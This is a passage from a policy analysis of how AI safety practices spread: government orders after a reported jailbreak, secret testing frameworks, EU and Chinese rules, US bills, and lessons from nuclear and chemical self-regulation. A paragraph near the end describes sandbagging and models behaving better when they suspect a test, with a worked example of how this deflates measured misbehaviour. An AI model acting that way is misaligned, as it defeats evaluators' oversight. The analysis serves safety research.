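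The officials may not have known enough to give such orders. Anthropic complained in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the government withdrew a product used by millions of people over an exploit that anyone could get elsewhere, which would support Rosen.

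But this account comes from the company that lost the sales, and the government has not published its own evidence. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* fairly notes in the government's favor that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so an apparent hole in them was a reason to act. Officials who have only a report of a jailbreak can't easily tell how serious it is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, how many tasks they work for, how easily an attacker could use them and how easily people could find them. If officials and companies had already agreed on a scale like that, the dispute might have ended within a day.

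The orders brought about less adoption than they seem to have, because they imposed staged deployment on two developers that already practiced it. Anthropic had staged the release of Mythos Preview without being told to, and OpenAI had its own restrictions on its most capable hacking models. The more lasting changes are in outside testing. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its own technical staff to help the testers. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often than before.

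The affair could also discourage outside testing. The directive followed from a report by outside researchers, and developers that saw Anthropic lose its best product for 18 days may be less willing to let outsiders look for faults. Such an order would also do little to restrict open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so it most affects developers that keep control of their models.

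### A secret framework and a dated accord

The voluntary review looked less voluntary after June. Tech Brew reported that Meta had also come under pressure to submit its models, and the Center for American Progress calls the system "voluntary" in name only. The White House finalized its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covers.

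Secrecy may have some security benefit, but it hinders the spread of a practice because developers can't copy a framework they haven't seen. The large companies had read the framework. Open-source developers have adopted the fewest practices, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government largely left them out of the preview.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a further accord with President Trump. The accord set no dates for its promises, but on December 3 the companies and the government's task force set deadlines for four of its main goals. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January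 deadlines for standards on controlling models and for reviews by company boards.

*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that it has no penalties for missing a date. Its terms resemble those of the Seoul commitments, but the companies have now seen the government take a model off the market. None of the leading developers had reported hiring auditors voluntarily, so if all six hire them within four weeks, the threat of an order will be a likely reason. SpaceX's response will be especially informative, because xAI had described no outside testing of Grok 4.1.

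### Why does Mistral score last?

Mistral's case suggests that regulation does not bring about adoption by itself. The company is based in France, has signed the EU's Code of Practice and has been subject to the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2025, but it came last in the Future of Life Institute's index.

Timing partly explains Mistral's poor grade. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, two months before the EU could begin enforcing the rules. Until then, Mistral risked little by falling short of them. The grade is evidence that a legal duty without penalties achieves little, but it isn't evidence of how well the fines will work.

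Some of what Mistral has done may also not be public. The Code requires signatories to give the AI Office their framework and a report on each covered model, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where that helps reduce the risks. Mistral could have sent regulators a complete framework and still have received an F from the institute. That would count as adoption, but it would not help other developers learn from the practice.

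It is also unclear whether the strictest rules apply to Mistral Large 3, the model the institute graded. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters a model uses for each word fragment, multiplied by the number of fragments in its training data. Mistral's announcement of the model gives 41 billion parameters in use at a time, so reaching 10^25 operations would take about

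10^25 / (6 × 41 × 10^9) ≈ 41 trillion fragments.

That is a lot of text, though not an impossible amount, and Mistral hasn't said how much it used. A developer whose flagship model is just below the threshold must give the EU some technical documentation but doesn't have to test for catastrophic risks. There are therefore three possible explanations for Mistral: the EU isn't enforcing the rules yet, Mistral is complying privately, or its model is below the threshold. Only the AI Office has the documents needed to determine which is correct.

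### Chinese rules and what Chinese developers test

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are more heavily regulated than one might guess from their index scores. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for public services that could influence opinion or mobilize people. A technical standard from February 2024 explains what the assessment involves and lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, unfair commercial practices, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

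The standard requires the developer to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions. When people check the model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from a list it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those sampled from a list it should answer. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything. None of these tests measures whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

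Chinese developers test for the kinds of harm that Chinese rules describe. DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* article on R1 compared the model with rivals on benchmarks for discrimination, harmful answers and resistance to jailbreaks. Z.ai has also worked on jailbreaks and on refusals, which its regulator checks. These companies mostly lack dangerous-capability evaluations and published safety frameworks, which no Chinese rule requires.

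Commercial motives could produce the same pattern, since customers notice an offensive answer sooner than a missing test for biological risk. Still, the Chinese developers have built demanding test programs around their government's priorities, which makes it hard to argue that they ignore safety or can't run such programs. If those priorities changed, the same staff and routines could take on some of the missing tests, although evaluating biological risk would require specialists that a content-safety team doesn't have.

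Those priorities may be changing. Hiscott and colleagues report that in July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke of the "staggering speed" of AI development and called for measures "to forestall loss-of-control". Posen would see this as the kind of alarm among top leaders that comes before intervention. But a speech does not bind developers, and good public evidence exists for only one recent change in a Chinese developer's release practice, Z.ai's two-week hold on GLM-5.3 in August.

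### The bills before Congress

By December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to turn the summer's improvised controls into law. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

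Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would require models to meet government standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities.

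The bills address Rosen's objection that officials don't know enough in different ways. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent organizations to verify models. This would give the government quick access to expertise, but the government would have to judge whether the verifiers are any good. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could test a model even before staff used it. This would build the government's own knowledge if it could hire enough people who might otherwise work for the developers.

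Any of the three would go well beyond SB 53, because a regulator could hold up a release regardless of what the developer had promised in its framework. They would also take effect late. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost as soon as the act passed, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. It is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, though only one Republican has formally backed it so far.

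## When does adoption change what a developer does?

Any of the three bills would give developers a strong reason to test their models, but a developer that runs a test only to satisfy a regulator may ignore the result. Sociologists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in schools, hospitals and large companies. They found that organizations often adopt a practice because of how it looks to outsiders, and their daily work may then change little.

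### Copying for the sake of legitimacy

In *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell describe three pressures that make organizations in the same field more alike. All three can lead an organization to adopt a practice for legitimacy, meaning that officials, customers and the public accept it as a proper organization of its kind.

Coercive pressure comes from the state or another powerful organization that can punish those who refuse, as Boxenbaum and Jonsson explain in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (2017), a review of this research. California's SB 53 is an example. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, since an organization that doesn't know what works tends to imitate one that seems successful. A developer writing its first safety framework has little to go on except the frameworks of companies like Anthropic and OpenAI.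 Normative pressure comes mainly from professions, whose members learn similar ideas of good conduct and take them from one employer to the next. Safety researchers who move between developers, government institutes and outside testers may spread such ideas in the same way.

Looking legitimate can benefit a company even when the practice itself does nothing. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite a 1998 study by Westphal and Zajac in which companies' market value rose when they adopted a well-regarded practice, whether or not they carried it out. In terms of the adoption condition, a developer that only announces a practice gains the reputation *R* and avoids most of the direct cost *C* and the cost of delay *D*.

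Organizations may also copy a practice because it works or saves money, so its spread doesn't prove that anyone adopted it for appearances. Boxenbaum and Jonsson complain that many researchers have not separated these motives. Developers could have adopted the twelve safety frameworks that METR counted in December 2025 for any of these reasons.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, describe how an organization responds when a practice that looks proper gets in the way of the work: it keeps the formal policy and lets its staff carry on much as before. They call this decoupling. Managers keep policy and practice apart by leaving the details to professionals, stating goals vaguely and avoiding data on results, as when hospitals count the patients they treat but try to ignore how many they cure.

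A gap between policy and practice can last without anyone lying, as long as staff and outsiders assume that everyone is acting in good faith and don't look too closely. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected organizations in the same industry to look similar on paper and differ in practice. OpenAI and xAI fit that description, since both have published frameworks but OpenAI tests its models far more thoroughly.

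### Unused policies and ineffective ones

Meyer and Rowan wrote about a gap between policy and practice. Meta likely showed this gap when it enforced a non-disparagement agreement despite having a written whistleblowing policy that the Future of Life Institute considered reasonable.

Bromley and Powell pointed out in 2012 that an organization can also carry out a policy in full without achieving the policy's purpose. They gave the example of a university that sets up a system to monitor the quality of its teaching and research, and uses it faithfully even though it knows the system measures quality badly.

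Red-teaming can have the same problem. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that no amount of it can support a promise that a model is safe. They compare it with software testing. A program with 60 independent yes-or-no branches has 2^60 possible paths, or about 10^18, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need more than 36 years to try them all. Testers therefore try a sample, but they have to assume how failures are distributed to infer how often the whole system fails. Red-teamers face the same difficulty, because nobody can try every prompt on a language model.

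A practice can be useful without providing a guarantee, though. For example, Spelda and Stritecky mention evidence that filters on a model's inputs and outputs make jailbreaks harder. Red-teaming becomes disconnected from its goal when a developer, or its audience, treats a completed round as proof that the model is safe.

An inspector can discover that a developer never ran a test it had promised, but would find nothing wrong if the developer ran every promised test, even if the tests were poor guides to real danger. Strict inspection could even make matters worse. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite Wijen's argument that where results are hard to observe, rigid rules leave people too little freedom to achieve the rules' purpose.

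Research on companies suggests that they are more likely to decouple, meaning they adopt a practice on paper but don't follow it, when someone they distrust forces the practice on them or when they doubt that it works. They are less likely to do so when someone with power over them cares about the practice and watches closely. Mistral objects to a handful of companies deciding what is safe for everyone, so it might decouple if regulators made it copy those companies' practices. The EU's AI Office would then have to check what Mistral does as well as read its framework.

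### What hospitals and chemical companies gained

Total quality management is a set of methods for reducing errors and improving routine work. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization Or Conformity?*, studied its spread among more than 2,700 US hospitals, using surveys and archival records. Early adopters tailored the methods to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters were more likely to take the standard version, and they gained legitimacy instead.

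The researchers also looked at hospitals' ties to one another. They expected early adopters to customize more when many of their partners used the methods, because they could learn from those partners, and late adopters with many such partners to conform more. They expected conformity to go with lower efficiency. AcaWiki's summary of the study, *Customization or conformity?*, reports strong support for their account as a whole.

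Hospitals that adopted early may already have been better run, or may have had problems that suited the methods. Kennedy and Fiss (2009), in *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion*, re-examined quality management in US hospitals and found that both early and late adopters hoped to gain efficiency and legitimacy. So a late adopter may be sincere but copy a version that doesn't fit. For instance, an open-weight developer that copied OpenAI's framework would get rules suited to a company that can monitor its users and withdraw a model.

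The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is a closer parallel to AI safety commitments. The US industry's trade association created it in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish one company from another, so careful companies had a reason to want careless ones to improve.

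Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities but set no targets for results. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

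King and Lenox tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, for the years 1987 to 1996. Because some chemicals are much more dangerous than others, they divided the pounds of each chemical that a facility released by the size of accidental spill that the law requires companies to report, and added up the results:

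weighted emissions = Σ (pounds released / reportable pounds).

The reportable amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A facility that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 50,000 pounds of the alcohol would therefore score 10 + 10 = 20. King and Lenox then estimated what a facility of the same size in the same branch of the industry would emit that year, and measured how far each facility's emissions were above or below that estimate.

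Firms that polluted more were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That second test relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it doesn't rule out that membership slowed improvement. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the program did harm, but they found no sign that it helped its members. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could point to real progress even if the program hadn't caused it.

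Other possible explanations for the slow improvement are that members reported their emissions more accurately or had already made the easy reductions. But King and Lenox think membership also worked as a "smoke screen". When many companies sign the same code, outsiders have more trouble telling which ones are careful, so a careless company can join to escape pressure. AI developers' voluntary pledges could have the same effect if nobody checks them.

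The American nuclear industry had more success with self-regulation, according to earlier research by Joseph Rees that King and Lenox discuss. Its association could turn to a government regulator that could close a plant. The association twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so sanctions may not fully explain its success.

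### Pressure on red teams

Interviews with red-teamers show that organizations can also weaken a safety practice without dropping it. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China. Ten worked for technology companies, including two at firms that red-team other companies' systems. Five were university researchers, one was an outside risk expert, and one was an engineer at a university and a government research institute. Their average age was 26, and two were women. Their work included racial and religious bias, online shopping and an AI therapist, and none listed biological weapons or loss of control as a specialty.

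Ren and colleagues describe "resistance", the refusal to make the changes that a finding calls for, as one of three organizational obstacles. Eleven interviewees said red-teaming began only after the software had been built, when serious changes are expensive. One team testing a weather prediction system got in through a back door and paused its sensors. The leaders had at first liked the team's fabricated disaster reports and considered using them for promotion, but they later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw. In another test, a manager hinted on the fifth day that the red team should let the defenders win.

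"Mediocrity" means doing just enough to avoid punishment. One red-teamer checked whether a government chatbot would repeat any of 4,000 to 5,000 banned terms, a test that could find only problems someone had already thought of. An engineer at an online retailer said the company didn't want to be the least compliant on safety, but would "aim to be the second least". That makes sense if regulators punish only the worst offender, so a stricter regulator could get better work out of the same team.

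"Inertia" leads red-teamers to find too few flaws. Some knew so much about how their colleagues had trained a model that they attacked it in the ways those colleagues expected. Elsewhere, a manager told testers to be imaginative and avoid published attacks, assuming the engineers had already fixed those. If the engineers hadn't, the red team would miss a flaw that any outsider could look up.

Red teams also tend to have little status. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted entirely of part-time interns. Rosen would expect such teams to lose arguments regardless of what they find.

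Ren and colleagues recruited these interviewees partly through one another, and the managers had no chance to respond. But they also cite similar findings from earlier interview studies on "responsible AI", which dealt more with fairness and ethics than with catastrophic risks. Ali and colleagues (2023) found that companies set ethics aside for product launches and wanted results expressed in metrics, and that reorganizations broke up the relationships the work depended on. Under these conditions, staff who raised concerns took a personal risk. Rakova and colleagues emphasized that a policy has little effect unless the organization's structure fits what its staff do every day. Both studies are older than the first safety frameworks, so developers had some warning that written policies might not be enough.

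### Four parts of a binding practice

A written policy is harder to ignore if it has a clear threshold, a named decision-maker, a required action and an outside check. This four-part test comes from no published study, though Stelling and colleagues looked for each of the parts in their much longer list of criteria. An invented rule shows how the parts fit together:

> If novices with access to the model complete at least 20% more steps of a test task than novices with only the internet, the chief risk officer must withhold the model until an outside laboratory confirms that its safeguards work. The laboratory will publish its conclusion.

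If a safety policy sets no threshold, managers can decide after seeing a result that it wasn't bad enough to act on. Everyone can wait for someone else to act if the policy doesn't name who decides. A rule that the company "may" withhold a model also allows the company to release it. Without an outside check, nobody else will know whether the company followed its rules.

The table applies the test to Anthropic's framework, one of the strongest, and xAI's, which is much weaker. Anthropic has revised its policy several times, so its entries combine versions from 2025 and 2026.

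| Part | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Partly: there are defined levels, but reviewers want them expressed in numbers | Partly: there are thresholds, but none for the deception results on Grok 4.1 |
| Decision-maker | Yes: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, jointly, under the 2025 policy | No |
| Required action | Partly: it must pause, but only in two situations that depend on its competitors | No: it "may" temporarily shut down a system |
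| Outside check | Partly: outsiders review some of its risk reports | No |

The Future of Life Institute also found that xAI has no procedure connecting its thresholds to release decisions. xAI could therefore release a model that crosses one of its thresholds without breaking any rule.

Anthropic's framework does much better but would still leave a lot to its managers' judgment. The test also doesn't account for a company's ability to rewrite its rules. Anthropic's earlier promise to pause would have scored higher for required action, until the company withdrew it. A binding policy would need some limit on revisions, such as a waiting period or an outsider's consent.

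The test measures only how hard it would be for a developer to back out, and a careful developer may never try.

### From show to substance

A policy adopted for show can still change an organization later. In a 1992 study that Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe, Lauren Edelman looked at how US employers responded to equal-employment and affirmative-action laws. Some created offices and rules that were meant to be largely symbolic. But the people they hired to run these offices took their jobs seriously, worked out what compliance should mean and eventually changed how the organizations operated.

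Similarly, an AI developer that publishes a framework to please regulators may have to hire someone to write its reports. That person will need a budget and test results, and can quote the company's promises to managers who refuse to provide them. Outsiders can quote those promises too. Under SB 53, a framework that began as public relations can become legally binding, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

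Responsible Care also improved, adding the outside checks and discipline that the first study had found missing. In 2002 The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* quoted a defender of the program who said that a new management system had replaced the old codes, and that a mandatory security program now included third-party checks. Andrew King, one of the two researchers, writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry also set up a system for disciplining companies that didn't comply. A 2005 study by King, Lenox and Ann Terlaak found that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. King credits the earlier criticism with part of the improvement, though he has an obvious interest in thinking so.

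This defense of partial adoption has limits. Boxenbaum and Jonsson also describe a company whose compliance program did not influence its sales staff. The program made the company look respectable while bad sales practices spread, until they were too common to hide. A safety framework could do the same harm if customers and officials stopped asking questions because of it.

Partial adoption is therefore most promising when the policy gives someone a job to do and outsiders can measure the results. xAI's framework names nobody who could do the work of Edelman's compliance officers. Measurement is a problem at every developer. Federal law made both members and non-members of Responsible Care report their emissions, which allowed King and Lenox to show that the program wasn't working. AI developers have no common duty to report how often their models help with attacks or get around safeguards,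 so a similar study would be very difficult.

### Tests that lose their value

Even a practice that a developer adopts in good faith can stop working. Developers learn what the usual tests contain and strengthen their models against them. Ren and colleagues found this with published lists of harms, which defenders used to prepare for attacks. The model then handles the listed problems better, which is useful, but a good score is then weaker evidence about how it handles unlisted ones.

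A more serious difficulty is that the model may recognize a test. Stelling and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a system conceals its dangerous capabilities, among the special risks of AI. A model could similarly behave better whenever it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of evaluations, the evaluators will measure a rate of 20% × 5% = 1%, a fifth of the rate in real use. If a later version suspects a test in 96% of evaluations, the measured rate will fall to 0.2%, although the model is no safer.

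A developer that hosts its own model can look for this problem by comparing test results with records of real use, as far as its privacy rules allow, but one that publishes the weights has far fewer such records.

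## How can safety practices reach laggards?

The right remedy depends on why a developer does not follow a safety practice. Tools and training suit a developer that is unable to adopt the practice, for example because it has nobody who can run a biology test. Incentives suit one that could adopt it but expects to lose by doing so. Outside checks suit one that claims to have adopted it but does not follow it, such as a developer that publishes a safety framework and ignores it.

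| Why the practice is missing | Remedy that fits | Remedy likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can't carry it out | Tools, outside testers and experienced staff | A fine, which pushes the developer to write a policy it can't follow |
| The developer expects to lose by it | Penalties, customers' demands, or a delay that rivals share | Free training, because managers can ignore what the trained staff find |
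| The developer has it only on paper | Outside checks of its tests and decisions | Credit for publishing policies, which produces more paper |

A badly matched remedy can also produce misleading evidence. If a government trains the staff of an unwilling developer and nothing changes, officials may conclude that training doesn't work and withhold it from a developer that needs it. Inspecting a developer before it is able to pass may mostly teach it to show inspectors less.

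A developer can need different remedies for different practices. For example, Z.ai may need an incentive to stage its releases, but it may need help to test for biological dangers.

### Making adoption cheaper

Help can reduce both the money and the organizational change that adoption requires in Horowitz's theory. The table applies his theory by analogy to four kinds of help.

| Kind of help | Effect on money | Effect on organizational change |
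|---|---|---|
| Shared evaluation software | The developer doesn't have to build its own. | Small, though staff can try a test before managers commit to it. |
| Published methods | The developer can skip some of the research. | Staff can point to a rival's policy when they argue with managers. |
| Outside testers | The developer needs fewer specialists. | Mixed: strangers get access to a model, but their careers don't depend on its release. |
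| Experienced staff | Salaries are high, but the developer avoids years of learning. | Large if the new staff are senior enough to influence releases. |

Britain's AI Security Institute offers software called Inspect, which runs tests on a model and records the results. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that an international network of government institutes used Inspect and a Singaporean counterpart, Project Moonshot, in a joint trial. A small developer could start with the same software but would still need good test questions and someone who could interpret the answers.

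Published methods can help persuade developers as well as support research. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company makes a commitment, its competitors find it harder to call that commitment impractical. They also suggested an improvement for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion they scored, so a developer that wants a better framework can work from a detailed list.

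SaferAI helped G42 write its framework and then ranked it third, which is the clearest sign that direct help can work. But G42 evidently wanted a framework, and a company can have a good policy without following it.

The Frontier Model Forum helps by supporting the biology trial, publishing technical reports, and funding safety research. Its research fund started with $10 million, a tenth of what Anthropic committed in usage credits for Mythos Preview alone.

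The Forum's membership limits how far this help spreads. At the end of 2024, its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The four highest-ranked companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index were all members or belonged to one, while the five lowest-ranked were outside the Forum. Non-members can read the Forum's reports, but they miss the conversations in which members explain what went wrong.

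### What the United States shared with nuclear rivals

Some know-how spreads only through such conversations. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied this problem in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) by examining when the United States helped other nuclear powers make their weapons safer. His main example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without authorization from detonating a nuclear weapon.

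In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. According to Bucknall and colleagues, both sides saw the benefit of preventing an accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. The United States withheld the technology from China in the 1990s. By then, engineers were building the locks deep into a weapon's electronics, so a useful explanation would have revealed much more about the weapon.

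Complex safety technology also depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that people learn on the job and can't fully write down. Scientists usually have to work together for a long time to pass it on, and either side might reveal secrets in the process. Ding therefore argues that transferring complex technology requires trust between the two countries' experts as well as political will.

American and Russian scientists had time to build that trust, working together from 1994 to 2005 on storing and monitoring nuclear material. Under security rules agreed on beforehand, they discussed procedures and general techniques but avoided specific weapon designs. A similar exchange with Chinese laboratories began in 1994 but ended in 1999, when a congressional report accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets.

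China's attitude doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) remembers the country as a latecomer that was "eager to learn". According to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. But experts from both countries met in July 2026 at a center outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

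Evaluation software resembles the early locks in that a developer can use it without learning anything about its author's best model. Interpreting the results takes more tacit knowledge. A tester has to notice when a model is performing below its ability or when a task is too easy to be informative, and a manual covers only some of these cases, so a laggard would learn more from working alongside experienced testers for a few months than from downloading their code.

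RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the history of the locks that such contacts take time to develop, so they have to begin before anyone urgently needs them. Researchers are ahead of governments in building these contacts. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country, though most of their papers have no foreign co-author.

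The nuclear cases are less useful for predicting whether laggards will want help. A government has a strong reason of its own to keep a rogue officer from launching its missiles, whereas much of the benefit of an AI safety practice goes to people other than the developer, so a laggard may turn down help that a nuclear power would have welcomed.

### Which AI safety methods are safe to share?

Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers of cooperating with a rival on AI safety: the work could make all AI systems more capable, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage. They conclude that shared protocols and methods for verifying claims are easier to cooperate on than evaluations and infrastructure such as computing clusters. The dangers in the table come mostly from their analysis, and the last column applies that analysis to laggards.

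| Method | Main danger | How to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines of safety frameworks and definitions of a reportable incident | Small, unless they go into national security | Publish them. |
| Evaluation software | Someone could tamper with shared code | Publish the code so that others can inspect it. |
| Standards for protecting model weights | Details could reveal weak points in existing defenses | Share the standard but not each company's measures. |
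| Tests of help with weapons | The questions can be sensitive, and a score shows a malicious developer whether it is making progress | Let vetted testers run them and report the results. |
| Elicitation techniques, which bring out a model's best performance | They could make a rival's model more capable | Limit them to trusted testers. |

The instruction to "think step by step" shows why elicitation is sensitive. It greatly improved language models' performance on many tasks, which helped both testers trying to find the upper limit of a model's abilities and anyone who wanted better answers. Some developers have since built it into their products.

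RAND is more cautious than Bucknall and colleagues, and suggests that the United States may be safer avoiding technical cooperation with China altogether and discussing risk management protocols or incident reporting instead. Both positions would allow work on safety frameworks, which Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek all lack. That work could build on the voluntary safety commitments that a think tank under a Chinese ministry has published and several leading Chinese developers have signed.

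The safety methods that are easiest to share are also the easiest to adopt only on paper. For example, a framework without dangerous-capability evaluations gives managers nothing to act on. A vetted group could test a laggard's model and share the results, but withhold the test questions because they could help the laggard make the model more dangerous. The laggard would still depend on the testers, so this arrangement works best as a first step.

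### How the nuclear industry policed itself

A laggard that doesn't want to adopt a practice needs pressure more than help. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best-known example of an industry pressing its own members to be safer. Utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident damaged the whole industry's reputation, and operators realized that another accident would do the same. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," a nuclear executive told Claims Journal (2010).

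The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a presidential commission set up after the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. Its report, *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), describes INPO's inspections at the time. About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks preparing, two at the site, and one or two on the report. Visiting inspectors could take good ideas home, so inspections spread practices as well as checking them.

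INPO gave each site a grade from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president read out all the grades to the chief executives of the 26 utilities in a private room, and anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated the operators of the top plants and didn't mention the others.

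The grades also affected operators' insurance premiums. Their jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), looked at INPO's assessments and charged top-rated sites less. An operator that left INPO would have had to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and none ever tried.

Peer pressure alone did not always work. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where they found employees sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but it wasn't satisfied with the response. Its concerns prompted the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission to order a shutdown. INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the first warnings.

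The industry's record improved a lot. Plants had fewer emergency shutdowns, and the commission reports that a measure of workers' radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. Regulators also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an inspector can be impartial when the industry pays for it. INPO's secrecy makes its impartiality hard for outsiders to judge.

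### What AI developers lack

AI developers could easily afford a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million for each of the 104 reactors it covered. But AI developers lack several of the other conditions that made INPO effective.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | One accident hurt all of them. | A disaster probably would too, but a smaller failure can send customers to a rival. |
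| Limited competition | Most sold power in separate territories. | They compete for the same customers and staff. |
| Openness among members | They used a small number of known reactor designs. | They treat training methods and unreleased models as secrets. |
| A regulator | It could shut down any plant. | The EU can fine them, but no US agency has a standing power to approve or stop releases. |
| An insurer that insists on inspections | NEIL did. | No comparable insurer covers their catastrophic risks. |

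In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) sees the Frontier Model Forum as a possible beginning of such a body, but with a very long way to go. The Forum doesn't grade its members in front of one another, and the developers that most need inspecting aren't members.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, also explains why well-meaning developers would need a body like this. Suppose nine developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous kind of model to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^9, or about 37%. Sharing evidence before a release would let the others point out the mistake, though somebody would still need the power to stop a developer that didn't listen.

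The oil industry's response to the commission shows that the conditions under which a safety institute operates matter more than its form. The commission insisted that a new safety institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which had a record of lobbying against stricter rules. Instead, the API itself set up the industry's Center for Offshore Safety. The center has outside auditors assess its members' safety programs, but a lobby group is badly placed to demand more of its members than they want to do.

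INPO could also wait two years between inspections because a reactor changes slowly. A leading AI developer may release several models in that time. An AI version of INPO would have to inspect how a developer tests its models and makes decisions, and check important models separately between inspections.

### Rankings, customers and insurers

Public rankings put pressure on developers without anyone's consent. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. The AI Safety Index shows little sign of this response so far. Of the eight companies included in both of the last two editions, seven scored lower in the later one and only Meta improved. The average score fell by 0.16 points.

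The two editions aren't fully comparable, and the companies might have done even worse without the index. Still, a poor grade may be why xAI stopped answering the survey. INPO told only chief executives and site managers how a plant had done, which gave operators less reason to hide problems. But keeping grades private also prevents customers and voters from using them.

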